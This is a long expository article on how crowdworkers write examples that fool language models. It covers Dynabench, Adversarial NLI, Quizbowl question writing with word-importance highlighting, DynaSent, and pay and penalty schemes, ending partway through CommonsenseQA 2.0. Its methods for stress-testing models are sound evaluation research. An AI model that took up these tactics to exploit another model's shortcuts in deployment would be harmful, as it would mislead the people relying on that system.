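# How people write examples that fool language models: incentives and tactics in crowdsourced adversarial data

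## What it means to write examples against a model

In adversarial data collection, researchers ask people to write sentences or questions that a language model will get wrong and other people will get right. They use these examples to find out where the model fails, and often to train a better one. *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), a post from Facebook's AI research arm, now Meta AI, announced a website for this work and gave a restaurant review as its example. The review opens with "The tacos are to die for!" and goes on, "It stinks I won't be able to go back there anytime soon!"

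A person reads praise in both sentences. "To die for" is an idiom for something excellent, and "stinks" refers to the reviewer being unable to return, which is disappointing only if the food was good. A program that sorts reviews into praise and complaint may have learned from thousands of earlier reviews that "die" and "stinks" appear mostly in complaints. If it gives those words more weight than the phrases around them, it will label this review a complaint. Meta AI used the taco review only as an illustration, saying that a model "might misunderstand" it, and did not report any model's actual answer.

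### The people involved and what counts as success

A writer tries to fool a model, called the target model, while composing an example. If the target model's answer differs from the writer's, the example is a fooling example. A second person, the validator, then checks whether the writer's answer is right. If validators confirm it, the example is a verified fooling example.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes the goal as writing examples that "a target model will misclassify, but that another person will not". Without the second condition, a writer could label a plainly hostile review as praise and claim success whenever the model disagreed. Writers can also mislabel examples by mistake. In the first round of *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), a large project on inference, the target model disagreed with the writer on 29.7 percent of examples,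 but the cases where validators backed the writer made up only 18.3 percent of all examples. Accepting the writers' labels without checking would have made the model's error rate about 60 percent higher.

That 18.3 percent is a verified error rate, the number of verified fooling examples divided by the number of examples submitted. A round is one cycle of collecting examples against a fixed target model or set of models, and researchers usually retrain before the next round. The rate tends to fall as models improve, but it also depends on the writers' skill and the difficulty of their source texts, so Nie and colleagues treat it as a measure of the model only on the assumption that both stay constant.

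A person writing examples against a model asks it an ordinary question and hopes for a wrong answer. This differs from trying to get a model to break its safety rules and produce forbidden output, which is often called jailbreaking.

### Three tasks

Most of the early work used tasks with a small set of possible answers. The simplest is sentiment classification, in which the model labels a text as positive, negative or, in some versions, neutral. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) suggested changing the positive sentence "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!", which is still positive but contains a word that a simple classifier may take for anger. The taco review, from three years later, works the same way.

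In natural language inference, the model reads a text (the context) and a statement about it (the hypothesis), then decides whether the hypothesis is true, false or undetermined given the context. These labels are usually called entailment, contradiction and neutral. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained the task to their workers with the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field." Given that caption, "There are animals outdoors" is true, "The pets are sitting on a couch" is false, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" could be either.

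The right label can depend on a convention about whether both sentences describe the same event. Suppose the context is that a boat sank in the Pacific Ocean and the hypothesis is that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The hypothesis is false if both sentences concern the same sinking, and undetermined if they may concern different ones. Bowman and colleagues reduced the problem by having both sentences describe a single photographed scene. Adversarial writers looking for disagreement between model and person will run into such cases, and the model's label is not always the wrong one.

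In extractive question answering, a model answers a question by copying a span of words from a passage. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) uses a paragraph which mentions that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. When asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, the model should copy "John Elway".

These tasks are suitable because a person can determine whether the model was wrong. Question answering still needs a rule for when two answers match, since a model may copy "Elway" where the writer marked the full name. The question-answering data on Dynabench was collected with a procedure that counted the model as fooled only if its answer and the writer's shared too few words. Kiela and colleagues postponed tasks in which the model writes free text, because it is much less clear what would count as fooling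 the model in those tasks.

### Why a fixed test was not enough

The older way to measure a model is to collect a large set of examples once, train the model on most of them and score it on the rest. By the late 2010s, scores on such tests were rising very fast. Meta AI estimates that researchers took about 18 years to match people at reading handwritten digits on the MNIST test, and about one year to beat them on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. Yet the same models failed on sentences that any reader would find easy.

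Part of the explanation is shortcuts, surface patterns that often give the right answer without the reasoning the task calls for. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) looked for them in SNLI, the collection of some 570,000 pairs that Bowman's team had gathered. Workers had written three hypotheses for each caption, and they seem to have developed habits. For a false hypothesis, they used "nobody" or "no", or said the people in the photo were sleeping. For an undetermined one, they added a purpose, and for a true one, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Some of the habits may come from the instructions. The word "outdoors" appeared in the sample answer about the dogs and became one of the most reliable signs of a true hypothesis.

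The team then trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the text each one was about. It labelled 67 percent of the SNLI test set correctly, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 34 percent. On MultiNLI, a later collection drawn from more varied sources, it labelled about 53 percent correctly.

Gururangan and colleagues also tested how far inference models that read both sentences depended on the same habits. They divided the test examples into those their context-blind classifier got right (the easy part) and those it got wrong (the hard part). The best of three strong models scored 93.4 percent on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7 percent on the hard part. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the patterns. That seems fair, but 72.7 percent is still about twice what guessing would give, so the models had learned something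 about how the two sentences relate. The overall score was not enough to tell how much, because the same workers' habits shaped both the training and test examples.

Other tasks had the same problem. Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, note that in one set of trivia questions the word "martensite" appears only when the answer is steel, so a program can answer those questions with a single if–then rule, without knowing anything about metallurgy. Meta AI notes that "2" is often the right answer when a question about a picture begins "how many".

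These patterns have persisted. Eight years after *Annotation Artifacts*, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again finds a context-blind model treating "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as marks of a false hypothesis in SNLI. When *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) gave RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, contexts with no useful information, the model did worse than random guessing on hypotheses without the telltale patterns. Replacing the human workers does not obviously help either. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a context-blind classifier trained on SNLI scored 88 percent on examples that GPT-4 wrote, against 72 percent on SNLI itself. These results cover only inference datasets and fairly small models trained on them, so they don't show how much a large general model of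 2026 relies on shortcuts when it reads. For question answering, *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) checked seven shortcuts known from earlier work and found five significant for most of the models it evaluated.

Deleting the easy examples to remove shortcuts can create new ones. For example, removing every false hypothesis that contains "no" makes "no" a sign that the hypothesis is true or undetermined. Some easy examples are also worth keeping because they reflect true facts, such as that a dog is an animal.

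When a person writes examples against a model, nobody has to list the model's shortcuts in advance. If the model answers "2" whenever it sees "how many", a writer who can see its answers will soon notice and ask about a picture with three of something.

### Why people rather than programs

Programs can also produce adversarial examples. This works well for images, where a program can add noise too faint for a person to notice and change the model's answer without changing what the picture shows. It is harder with text because, as Jia and Liang point out, changing even one word of a paragraph can change its meaning, and with it the right answer. Programs have therefore mostly kept to edits that are unlikely to change the meaning, such as adding typing errors, swapping letters or replacing "What has" with "What's". More ambitious rewrites tend to fail. When Wallace and colleagues ran an automatic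 paraphraser on their trivia questions, only 3 percent of the results were valid paraphrases.

Jia and Liang left the passage unchanged and added a sentence at the end that resembles the question without answering it. After a paragraph about John Elway, they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", and a model that had correctly answered "John Elway" switched to "Jeff Dean". Across sixteen published models, the average score, a measure of word overlap with the right answer, fell from 75 to 36 percent. Human scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 on a version of the test that added one such sentence at random. The result exposes only one kind of weakness, the inability to tell a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. The method also wasn't fully automatic, because crowd workers had to fix the grammar of the added sentences and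 discard the bad ones.

A human writer has more freedom because she knows what her new sentence means and can change the answer to match. She can also react to what the model does. Wallace and colleagues describe a question whose answer is the composer Brahms. The writer's opening clue names Karl Ferdinand Pohl, and the model answers correctly at once. The writer sees that Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page, so she replaces it with "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein" and adds a detail about a disputed theme, changes that no rule for swapping letters or synonyms would have produced. The model then guesses Chopin.

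The resulting questions were harder for a neural model but did not appear to be harder for people. In a live trial with sixty questions of each kind, experienced trivia players answered 89.7 percent of the adversarial questions correctly and 84.2 percent of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A neural model that the writers had never worked against dropped from 54.1 percent on ordinary questions to 32.4 percent on adversarial ones.

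Human and automatic work can overlap. In the 2017 contest that Ettinger and colleagues organised, two of the four teams attacking sentiment classifiers generated their sentences with programs and had people check or select them. Wallace and colleagues expected people to discover tactics that programs would then imitate. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) raises the possibility that researchers could eventually find shortcuts by inspecting a trained model's inner workings, without anyone writing examples.

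### From Beat the Machine to Dynabench

The idea predates the current kind of language model. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid workers to find web pages that an automatic filter for hate speech or adult content misjudged, with the largest rewards for errors the filter was most confident about. The workers were already trying to beat a model, but they searched for existing pages instead of writing their own examples.

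*Mastering the Dungeon* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced Mechanical Turker Descent, in which crowd workers competed over several rounds to train the best dragon in a text adventure game. The workers were trying to teach a model, not fool one, and *Beat the Machine* had appeared six years earlier, so Meta AI's post is generous in crediting the project with introducing the idea behind Dynabench. Also in 2017, Ettinger and colleagues ran Build It Break It, The Language Edition, a contest in which "breakers" made small changes to existing sentences so that a system would get one version right and the other wrong.

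*Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2018), the first version of the trivia project, asked people who write questions for quiz tournaments to stump a model while watching its guesses. In 2019, Adversarial NLI brought the approach to ordinary crowd workers, collecting more than 160,000 examples over three rounds, with a stronger target model in each. The Dynabench platform opened in September 2020 with four tasks: inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech detection. In 2021, Kiela and colleagues reported verified error rates between 33 and 44 percent, but warned that these were not necessarily comparable across tasks because the models and interfaces differed.

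Meta AI's post launching Dynabench also gives two examples of how writers might fool a model. They can try "making the system focus on the wrong word", as the taco review does with "stinks", or use "clever references to real-world knowledge that the machine does not have access to". The post does not report how often writers used either tactic or how often either one worked.

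## Setting up the task: the model, the source text and what writers are shown

The conditions researchers set influence the tactics writers choose. A passage full of dates encourages writers to make statements about dates, and highlighting the words a model relies on encourages them to replace those words. The Adversarial NLI procedure shows where researchers make these choices.

### One round of Adversarial NLI

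Nie and colleagues hired writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each writer received a context and a label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit that label. The instructions asked for a statement that was "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither, given the context, rather than using the labels' technical names.

When the writer submitted a hypothesis, the screen showed the probability that the model gave to each of the three labels. If the model chose the required label, the writer tried again with the same context. A drop in the probability of the required label told the writer that the last change had helped. The task ended when the model made an error or the writer ran out of tries, with a limit of five in the first round and ten in later rounds.

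One context from the first round is a short biography of the Mexican newspaper editor Roberto Javier Mora García that mentions his assassination. The required label was "definitely correct", and the writer offered "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia." The model labelled the statement undetermined. Nie and colleagues asked writers to explain each success, and this writer guessed that the model had not recognised the phrase "laid waste". That may be right, but the phrase is also rarely used about a person, and the model had to infer a killer from the word "assassination". We can't tell from probabilities for three labels which of these caused the error, so the writers' reasons are best read as informed guesses.

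Other workers then checked the fooling examples. The researchers built the development and test sets from verified fooling examples only, but the training set also included hypotheses the model had labelled correctly. They trained new models on this data and earlier data, chose new contexts and started the next round.

The table gives the tries and the time that writers needed for each verified fooling example.

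| Round | Target | Contexts | Limit on tries | Mean tries (median) | Mean seconds (median) | Verified error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One BERT model | Wikipedia | 5 | 3.4 (2) | 199 (125) | 18.3% |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | Wikipedia | 10 | 6.4 (4) | 355 (189) | 8.1% |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models | Mixed | 10 | 6.4 (4) | 284 (157) | 8.6% |
| 3, Wikipedia part | Several RoBERTa models | Wikipedia | 10 | 7.4 (5) | 337 (190) | 6.9% |

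Nie and colleagues read the rising numbers as a sign that the models were becoming harder to fool. The fall in the error rate between the first two rounds supports this reading, but some of the increase in tries may come from the limit being raised from five to ten. The evidence from the third round is less clear. Its models had trained on more adversarial examples, yet the mean number of tries stayed at 6.4 and the mean time fell from 355 to 284 seconds. On Wikipedia contexts alone, which make for a fairer comparison with round 2, writers needed more tries but slightly less time on average. They may have become quicker at each attempt.

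### One target model or several

The first round used a single copy of BERT, a language model from 2018. Writers who face one fixed model can find a quirk specific to that copy and use it repeatedly. For the later rounds, Nie and colleagues trained several RoBERTa models that differed only in their random starting points. The system picked one at random each turn, so a trick that worked on only one of the models would often fail. This probably also made the feedback less reliable, because when a writer changed a word and the probabilities changed, part of the change could have come from the switch to another model.

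The examples that writers found under these conditions fooled more than one copy of the model. The target models in round 2 labelled only 19.3 percent of that round's test set correctly, and those in round 3 labelled 20.4 percent of theirs correctly. Guessing would score about 33 percent. If each example had fooled only one copy, the other copies would have labelled most of the examples correctly.

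The weaknesses were partly specific to RoBERTa, though. BERT is generally the weaker model, but with similar training data it scored 32.6 percent on the round 2 test and 33.4 percent on the round 3 test. Those scores are no better than guessing, but the models that writers had been working against failed more consistently on the same examples. For a fourth round on Dynabench, Kiela and colleagues combined two models with different architectures, partly to keep the data from reflecting the weaknesses of one kind of model too closely.

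The trivia study by Wallace and colleagues shows that the kind of target can greatly affect whether questions also fool other systems. In its second round, writers worked against either a search program, which matched the words of a question against stored text, or a neural network trained on about 110,000 earlier questions. Questions aimed at the search program also lowered the accuracy of the neural models, but those aimed at the neural network hardly affected the search program.

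Wallace and colleagues suggest that this is because the search program depends on specific words, while the neural network is more sensitive to phrasing. To fool the search program, writers removed familiar names. On average, 46 percent of the names in ordinary questions had appeared in training questions with the same answer, against 35 percent in questions aimed at the search program and 44 percent in those aimed at the neural network. Removing a name takes away a clue that any system might use, but the neural network could go wrong even when the clue was still there. In a question about Tiananmen Square, it had identified the answer from a mention of the *World Economic Herald*, but it failed after a writer added a clue about "the history of shaving", a joking name for a poster of Communist leaders that runs from the bearded Marx to the clean-shaven Mao. Such additions had little effect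 on search programs.

This study shows that a stronger or more modern target model doesn't automatically produce examples that are hard for other systems. But it is only one study with old models, so it is weak evidence that a simpler target is the better choice for researchers who want examples that trouble many systems.

### Wikipedia passages or mixed sources

For the first two rounds of Adversarial NLI, Nie and colleagues took passages of 250 to 600 characters from Wikipedia. They chose passages much longer than SNLI's photo captions because they expected longer texts to lead to harder examples. In the third round they added news stories, fiction, instructions from WikiHow, and transcripts of court proceedings and presidential debates.

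Most Wikipedia articles have dates in the first line, and writers used them. In the development sets of the first two rounds, numbers appeared in 72 and 73 percent of contexts and in 30 and 27 percent of hypotheses. In round 3, they appeared in 42 percent of contexts and 15 percent of hypotheses. By contrast, the share of contexts containing words such as "must" and "can" rose from 3 to 35 percent between rounds 2 and 3, and the share of hypotheses containing them rose from 2 to 14 percent.

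The project changed the source texts and the target models at the same time, so these figures can't separate their effects. Nie and colleagues think that Wikipedia's dates drew writers towards numbers. But by round 3 the models had trained on thousands of earlier examples, many of them about numbers, so writers may also have given up on arithmetic because it no longer fooled the models.

Mixing sources also hides some of the models' progress. The overall verified error rate rose slightly from round 2 to round 3, but on Wikipedia contexts it fell from 8.1 to 6.9 percent. Texts from the newly added sources were apparently harder for the models, or easier for writers to exploit.

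### A blank page or a sentence to edit

Sentiment classification doesn't require a passage to write about, so writers can start from scratch. *DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared this with giving writers a real sentence to edit, in small pilots on Dynabench against a RoBERTa model trained on the three-label version of the task. In the "No Prompt" condition, writers composed their own sentences. In the "Prompt" condition, they saw a sentence from a Yelp review and could change it as much as they liked. The instructions showed how "The team did a great job" might become "The host did a great job of making me feel unwanted." Writers had up to ten attempts per task.

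Almost nobody copied a prompt unchanged or ignored it completely. Some writers changed only a few words, and others departed a long way from the original. The edited sentences were longer than those written from scratch and closer in length to sentences in real reviews. They also had a more varied vocabulary. To check that this was not just an effect of length, the team repeatedly drew 100 sentences from each condition, took five words from each sentence and counted the different words. The samples from the Prompt condition contained far more different words.

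Writers in the No Prompt condition, who started from a blank page, tended to find a trick and reuse it. Many noticed that they could fool the model by attributing an opinion to someone else and then denying it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were ...". Dozens of their sentences follow this pattern. A model trained on them could learn a new shortcut, that "they said" signals a complaint. Potts and colleagues therefore dropped the condition and used only edited sentences in the development and test sets.

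The pilots support using prompts to get varied and natural sentences, but they don't show that prompts make a model easier to fool. About 19 percent of sentences across the whole Dynabench collection fooled the model, and Potts and colleagues do not break that figure down by condition.

Before using Dynabench, the team had searched about eight million Yelp reviews for existing sentences likely to mislead an earlier version of the model. Half of the sample came from one-star reviews in which the model had labeled a sentence positive and five-star reviews in which it had labeled one negative. The model was wrong on 47 percent of the sentences from the search. That is more than twice the rate at which writers fooled the newer model, but the newer model was harder to fool because the team had trained it on those sentences.

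The writers often produced sentences that mixed praise and complaint, but the model had no "mixed" label among its three. Validators did have a "mixed" option and used it often, so these sentences did not count as successes. Because the researchers had given writers and validators slightly different versions of the task, many writers used attempts on examples that could not succeed.

### Showing writers which words matter

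The probabilities in Adversarial NLI show a writer how close she is to fooling the model, but not why. Wallace and colleagues built an interface that gave writers more information. The writer typed a question on the right of the screen while the model's five best guesses appeared on the left. If the top guess was correct, the interface marked where in the question the model first got it. A panel below highlighted the words that contributed most to the guess. The display updated as the writer typed, and there was no time limit.

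The marked point matters because of the rules of Quizbowl, the trivia competition for which the writers normally write. A moderator reads out a question whose clues go from obscure to easy, and players may interrupt as soon as they know the answer. Writers wanted people to be able to answer by the end, so they could not hide the answer completely and could only try to make the model answer wrongly or late.

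For the search program, the highlighting showed which words had matched stored text. For the neural network, the researchers wanted to know how much the model's score for its answer would drop if a given word were missing. Testing this for every word after every keystroke would be slow, so they estimated it. The network represents each word i as a list of numbers, v_i. If f is the score for the answer, the importance of the word is approximately

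(∂f/∂v_i) · v_i

The first part measures how fast the score changes when the word's numbers change slightly. Multiplying by v_i estimates how much the score would change if all the numbers went to zero, which is roughly the same as removing the word. The estimate assumes that the rate stays constant as the numbers shrink, which is often untrue in a neural network.

The highlighting let writers quickly find the clues that gave the answer away. The writer of the Brahms question then mentioned the composer's "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", and the model recognised the title. Giving the title in German fooled it again.

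Wallace and colleagues also describe a writer's attempt to fool the search program with a question whose answer is "conic section". The question asked for the shapes made by passing a plane through a solid, a group that includes the ellipse and the parabola. The program answered correctly, and the interface highlighted "ellipse" and "parabola". The writer replaced the phrase containing both words with a description of the solid as one "whose area is given by one-third Pi r squared times height". The program then answered "sphere". The new clue is wrong, because the formula gives a cone's volume, not its area. A person would probably still understand the clue, but the case shows how easily a writer concentrating on the model can introduce an error.

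The same method failed on a question about Huey Long, a senator from Louisiana. The clues mentioned that he supported Paraguay in the Chaco War and that Milo Reno and Charles Coughlin endorsed his campaign. Following the highlighted words, the writer removed the clue about the war and then replaced Coughlin's name with "a Catholic priest and radio show host". The neural network answered "Huey Long" every time, and the writer gave up and submitted the question. It still included Reno's name and the fact that the man was a senator. Highlighting shows which words support the current answer, but not which other clues the model would use if those words were removed.

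Edits could also help the model. Another writer deleted the opening sentence of a question and found that the model reached the right answer sooner, then fixed the problem by changing the highlighted word "molecules" to "species".

In interviews, several writers said the interface was most useful for exposing stock clues, facts that question writers use so often that a model has seen them many times. One had written about the Congress of Vienna, the peace conference of 1814–15, using the fact that Kraków became a free city. The model recognised it at once, although the writer had not thought of it as a stock clue. These accounts and the records of edits suggest that the highlighting helped. But no group of writers worked without it, so we don't know how many more fooling examples it produced. It probably favours tactics that replace particular words and names, because it highlights those.

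Kiela and colleagues describe a similar feature in Dynabench, an "inspect model" option that shows how much each word, or piece of a word, contributed to the model's answer. It uses integrated gradients, a method that adds up the rates of change at many points between a blank input and the actual text, whereas the Quizbowl estimate depends on a single rate. With the taco review, a writer could use it to check whether "stinks" had pulled the model towards a negative label. Writers on Dynabench also explain their examples, and in the fourth inference round they explain separately why the label is right and why the model might be wrong.

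### Who writes and who coaches them

In the trivia study, 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. They wrote questions for tournaments, so they knew their subjects well and were used to judging what other people would find difficult. Crowdworkers can produce far more examples, but researchers usually know little about them beyond their record on the platform. For DynaSent, Potts and colleagues required workers to live in the United States, speak English and have completed at least 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of 98 percent. Workers also had to answer eight questions about the task correctly before they could start.

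For hate speech, Kiela and colleagues instead hired analysts and gave them training and regular feedback, because what counts as hateful depends so much on context. They also expected linguists to become essential as models improved, noting that ordinary crowdworkers already fooled the model in fewer than one in ten attempts in the later rounds of Adversarial NLI.

Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, tested whether linguists could help by coaching crowdworkers. The workers wrote true, false and undetermined statements about sentences from *Slate* magazine. They had no target model to fool. One group of 37 workers received only the basic instructions, a second group of 30 also received advice from linguists that changed from week to week, and a third group of 32 received the same advice and could talk to the linguists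 in a chatroom. Each group wrote about 3,500 examples a week for five weeks.

After each week, five linguists trained models on the new examples and looked for shortcuts. They then banned five to seven words for each label. By the last week, workers writing false statements could not use "no", "not", "never" or "nothing", among others. The linguists also offered twelve optional challenges for a small extra payment. One was to use a word under one label that was banned under another. Given a sentence that called inflation a poison, "not a useful medicine", a worker wrote the true statement that inflation "is not supposed to be a useful medicine", which breaks the link between "not" and falsehood. Another challenge asked for background knowledge not stated in the text. Workers with advice alone attempted it in about 33 percent of cases, and those with the chatroom in about 16 percent.

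Coaching made the examples harder for models, which scored about five points lower on the validated examples of the two coached groups than on those of the uncoached group. A classifier that wasn't shown the context also did worse on the coached groups' data, and the gap widened over the five weeks, though the widening was only just significant (p = 0.049). But models trained on the coached examples did no better on MultiNLI or Adversarial NLI. The chatroom made no measurable difference, and only 16 workers were still active in it by the fourth week. With the linguists' time counted at 40 dollars an hour, coaching raised the cost of an example by 31 percent, and coaching with the chatroom raised it by 59 percent.

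So linguists can steer workers away from shortcuts the linguists have already found, which is useful for building a test. The experiment doesn't show whether linguists would be better than crowdworkers at finding a model's weaknesses, because nobody in it was trying to fool a model.

### Writers copy what they see

Instructions can also steer writers unintentionally. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied the instructions for 14 datasets, most of them for question answering. For each dataset, they identified the most common word pattern in the sample items shown to workers, then counted how often it appeared in the items workers wrote. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7 percent of the samples and 60.5 percent of the workers' items.

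Some of these patterns are common ways to begin a question in English. Several datasets have "What" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did" as their main pattern, and workers would surely have written many such questions without seeing any samples. The pattern in Quoref, a dataset meant to test whether a model can tell which person or thing an expression refers to, is harder to explain this way. About 36 percent of its samples began with "What is the name" or a close variant, and so did about 59 percent of the questions that workers wrote, although the task allows many other kinds of question. Parmar and colleagues also compared questions written with and without samples in the instructions, for Quoref and for a dataset about time. The main pattern was much less common without the samples in both datasets, which is better evidence of copying than the averages are.

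Having a model to fool does not seem to stop workers from repeating the pattern in the samples they are shown. One of the 14 datasets Parmar and colleagues studied is DROP, a set of questions about numbers that Potts and colleagues list among adversarial datasets. In DROP, 70 percent of the samples and 62.5 percent of the questions workers wrote were "how many" questions about field goals, years, yards, points or touchdowns. Showing more samples is not enough either, since workers exaggerated the pattern in several datasets that had relatively many samples. Parmar and colleagues recommend building up a varied pool of samples and showing each worker a different selection from it.

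DynaSent showed workers a sentence about a host who made a guest feel unwanted, both in the instructions and, slightly reworded, in the questions they had to answer before starting. Finding many sentences of that form in the data is therefore weak evidence that writers discovered the tactic for themselves.

Individual writers also have habits that a model can learn. Nie and colleagues guarded against this by reserving some writers for the test set, so that the models never trained on their examples. RoBERTa, trained on all three rounds, scored 53.7 percent on the full test set and 49.7 percent on the examples from the reserved writers. Nie and colleagues call such differences negligible and conclude that their models do not rely too much on individual style. The four-point gap is small compared with the models' other failures, but BERT shows a similar gap, scoring 49.3 and 44.2 percent, so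 the models probably still depend somewhat on familiar writers.

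## Paying and motivating the writers

Researchers pay crowdworkers to write examples that fool models, and how they calculate the pay affects which examples are worth a worker's time. If writers earn a bonus whenever the model disagrees with their label, they can collect it by giving a wrong label or asking a question with no clear answer. Attenberg and colleagues ran into this problem in 2011 with *Beat the Machine* and changed their rules several times to deal with it.

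### How Beat the Machine changed its rules

At first, workers earned 1 cent for every five web addresses they submitted and up to 50 cents for each page that the filter for hate speech or adult content got wrong. Trusted judges took between a few minutes and a few hours to decide what each page contained, so workers couldn't tell whether they were doing well. The researchers then showed workers the filter's classification immediately and awarded provisional points, which turned into cash after a judge checked the page.

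This version had problems too. Attenberg and colleagues wanted hateful pages that the filter let through, but workers found it easier to look for harmless pages that it called hateful, because harmless pages vastly outnumber hateful ones. Suppose one page in a thousand contains hate speech, and the filter correctly classifies 95 percent of hateful pages and 95 percent of harmless ones. A person checking pages at random would have to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page the filter had missed, and would also find about 1,000 harmless pages it had wrongly flagged. Some workers also cheated by submitting random addresses and always claiming that the filter was wrong.

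The researchers responded by splitting the job in two, so that a worker looked either for missed hateful pages or for wrongly flagged harmless ones. In the first job, the system could immediately reject any page that the filter clearly classified as hateful. The researchers also tied the bonus to the filter's confidence. A worker earned the full 50 cents if the filter was wrong with almost complete confidence, and proportionally less if it was wrong with only 75 percent confidence. Even a page that the filter classified correctly earned a small bonus if the filter's confidence was low.

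Under the final rules, more than 25 percent of the pages workers submitted against the adult-content filter exposed an error, as did 27 percent of those submitted against the hate-speech filter. When people checked a sample spread evenly across the filters' confidence scores, they found errors in 16 percent of cases for the adult-content filter and 9 percent for the hate-speech filter. In a quarter of the errors workers found, the filter had labeled the page harmless with complete confidence.

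These results show that paying people to search for errors finds more errors, and more serious ones, than checking a sample. They don't show how much the confidence-based bonus contributed, because no group worked for a flat bonus. Tying the bonus to the filter's confidence also makes lying more profitable, since a false claim of error pays most when the filter is confident and right, so the scheme depends on judges who are hard to fool.

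### A bonus only for verified fooling examples

Later projects with language models still checked the examples but mostly stopped tying pay to the model's confidence. In Adversarial NLI, Nie and colleagues paid writers a standard rate plus a bonus for each verified example that fooled the model. They raised the payments as the rounds became harder.

Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) used a similar rule in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* to build AdVQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. Writers reported when they thought the model's answer was wrong. They earned a bonus if two other people confirmed the error and agreed that the question was valid, meaning that a person needed the image to answer it and could answer it from the image alone.

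Validators upheld a much larger share of writers' claims that the model had erred in AdVQA than in Adversarial NLI. AdVQA's writers claimed an error on 33,074 of 75,669 questions, and validators upheld 28,522 of those claims, or 86 percent. In Adversarial NLI, the published error rates imply that validators upheld about 62 percent of apparent successes in the first round and 49 percent in each of the later two. Since neither project paid the bonus for rejected claims, the difference probably comes from the tasks. Two people looking at a photo can usually agree on whether a television is an LG or a Sony, but they may well disagree about whether a statement is false or undetermined.

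In both projects, the writer's task also ended as soon as the model seemed to be fooled. An AdVQA writer who kept failing could skip the image after three questions or stop after ten. Letting writers give up limits the time they spend on images where they are unlikely to succeed, but the images on which the model was hardest to fool are probably underrepresented in the data as a result.

Ending the task as soon as the writer fools the model rewards speed. A writer who succeeds on the first try can go straight to the next paid task, whether or not validators later accept the example.

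### When checking is not enough

A bonus that depends on checking can still favour bad examples, as some invented figures show. Suppose a careful tactic fools the model 20 percent of the time, validators uphold 90 percent of its successes, and each attempt takes 3 minutes. An ambiguous tactic, such as asking a question with two defensible answers, fools the model 60 percent of the time. Validators uphold only 20 percent of those successes, but each attempt takes 1 minute.

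Let b be the bonus. If the researchers pay for every apparent success, the careful tactic earns an average of 0.20b per submission and the ambiguous one 0.60b. If they pay only for verified successes, the careful tactic earns more, with an average of 0.20 × 0.90 × b = 0.18b per submission compared with 0.60 × 0.20 × b = 0.12b for the ambiguous one.

But a writer who wants to earn the most per hour will compare pay per minute. The careful tactic earns 0.18b ÷ 3 = 0.06b a minute, while the ambiguous tactic still earns 0.12b. The writer earns more by submitting three ambiguous examples in the time it takes to write one careful example, even though validators will reject most of the ambiguous ones that fool the model.

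A penalty for rejected examples can change this. Let c be the amount a writer loses each time the model is fooled but validators reject the example, which happens in 2 percent of careful attempts and 48 percent of ambiguous ones. Writers then earn (0.18b − 0.02c) ÷ 3 a minute with the careful tactic and 0.12b − 0.48c with the ambiguous one. These are equal when c is about 0.13b, and with any larger penalty writers earn more with the careful tactic.

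Too large a penalty discourages difficult examples, because validators may mistakenly reject fair questions that they find hard. Suppose a third tactic produces difficult but fair questions that fool the model 40 percent of the time. Validators uphold only 60 percent of these successes, and each attempt takes 3 minutes. The table shows the average pay per minute for all three tactics.

| Tactic (invented figures) | Bonus for any fooling example | Bonus for verified ones only | Same, with penalty of 0.2b | Same, with penalty of 0.5b |
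|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.067b | 0.060b | 0.059b | 0.057b |
| Ambiguous | 0.600b | 0.120b | 0.024b | −0.120b |
| Difficult but fair | 0.133b | 0.080b | 0.069b | 0.053b |

With a penalty of 0.2b, the difficult questions pay best. At 0.5b, a writer does slightly better with the safer careful tactic.

Paying a flat fee for each completed task makes the problem worse when the task ends once the model is fooled. If there is no limit on tries, a writer using the careful tactic needs five attempts on average to fool the model, which takes 15 minutes. A writer using the ambiguous tactic needs fewer than two on average, which takes about 1 minute and 40 seconds, and would therefore collect the flat fee nine times as often. Raising the fee could make ambiguity more attractive, even if the bonus goes only to verified examples.

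### Points and penalties in a game

*CommonsenseQA 2.0* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2022) used penalties in a game for Mechanical Turk workers. Players wrote a yes-or-no question or a true-or-false statement, saw the model's answer, and marked it right or wrong. The screen showed a suggested topic and linking phrase, such as "playing card" and "is capable of", which one player combined into "A playing card is capable of cutting soft cheese".

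Players earned 5 points for beating the model, plus 4 for using the suggested topic and 4 for using the linking phrase. If the model was right, they still got 3 points. The researchers deducted 3 points for a question they discarded and 2 points when the final answer, based on validators' judgments, differed from the player's. They paid players $4.40 for 300 points, so beating the model with both phrases earned about 19 cents and a failed attempt about 4 cents.

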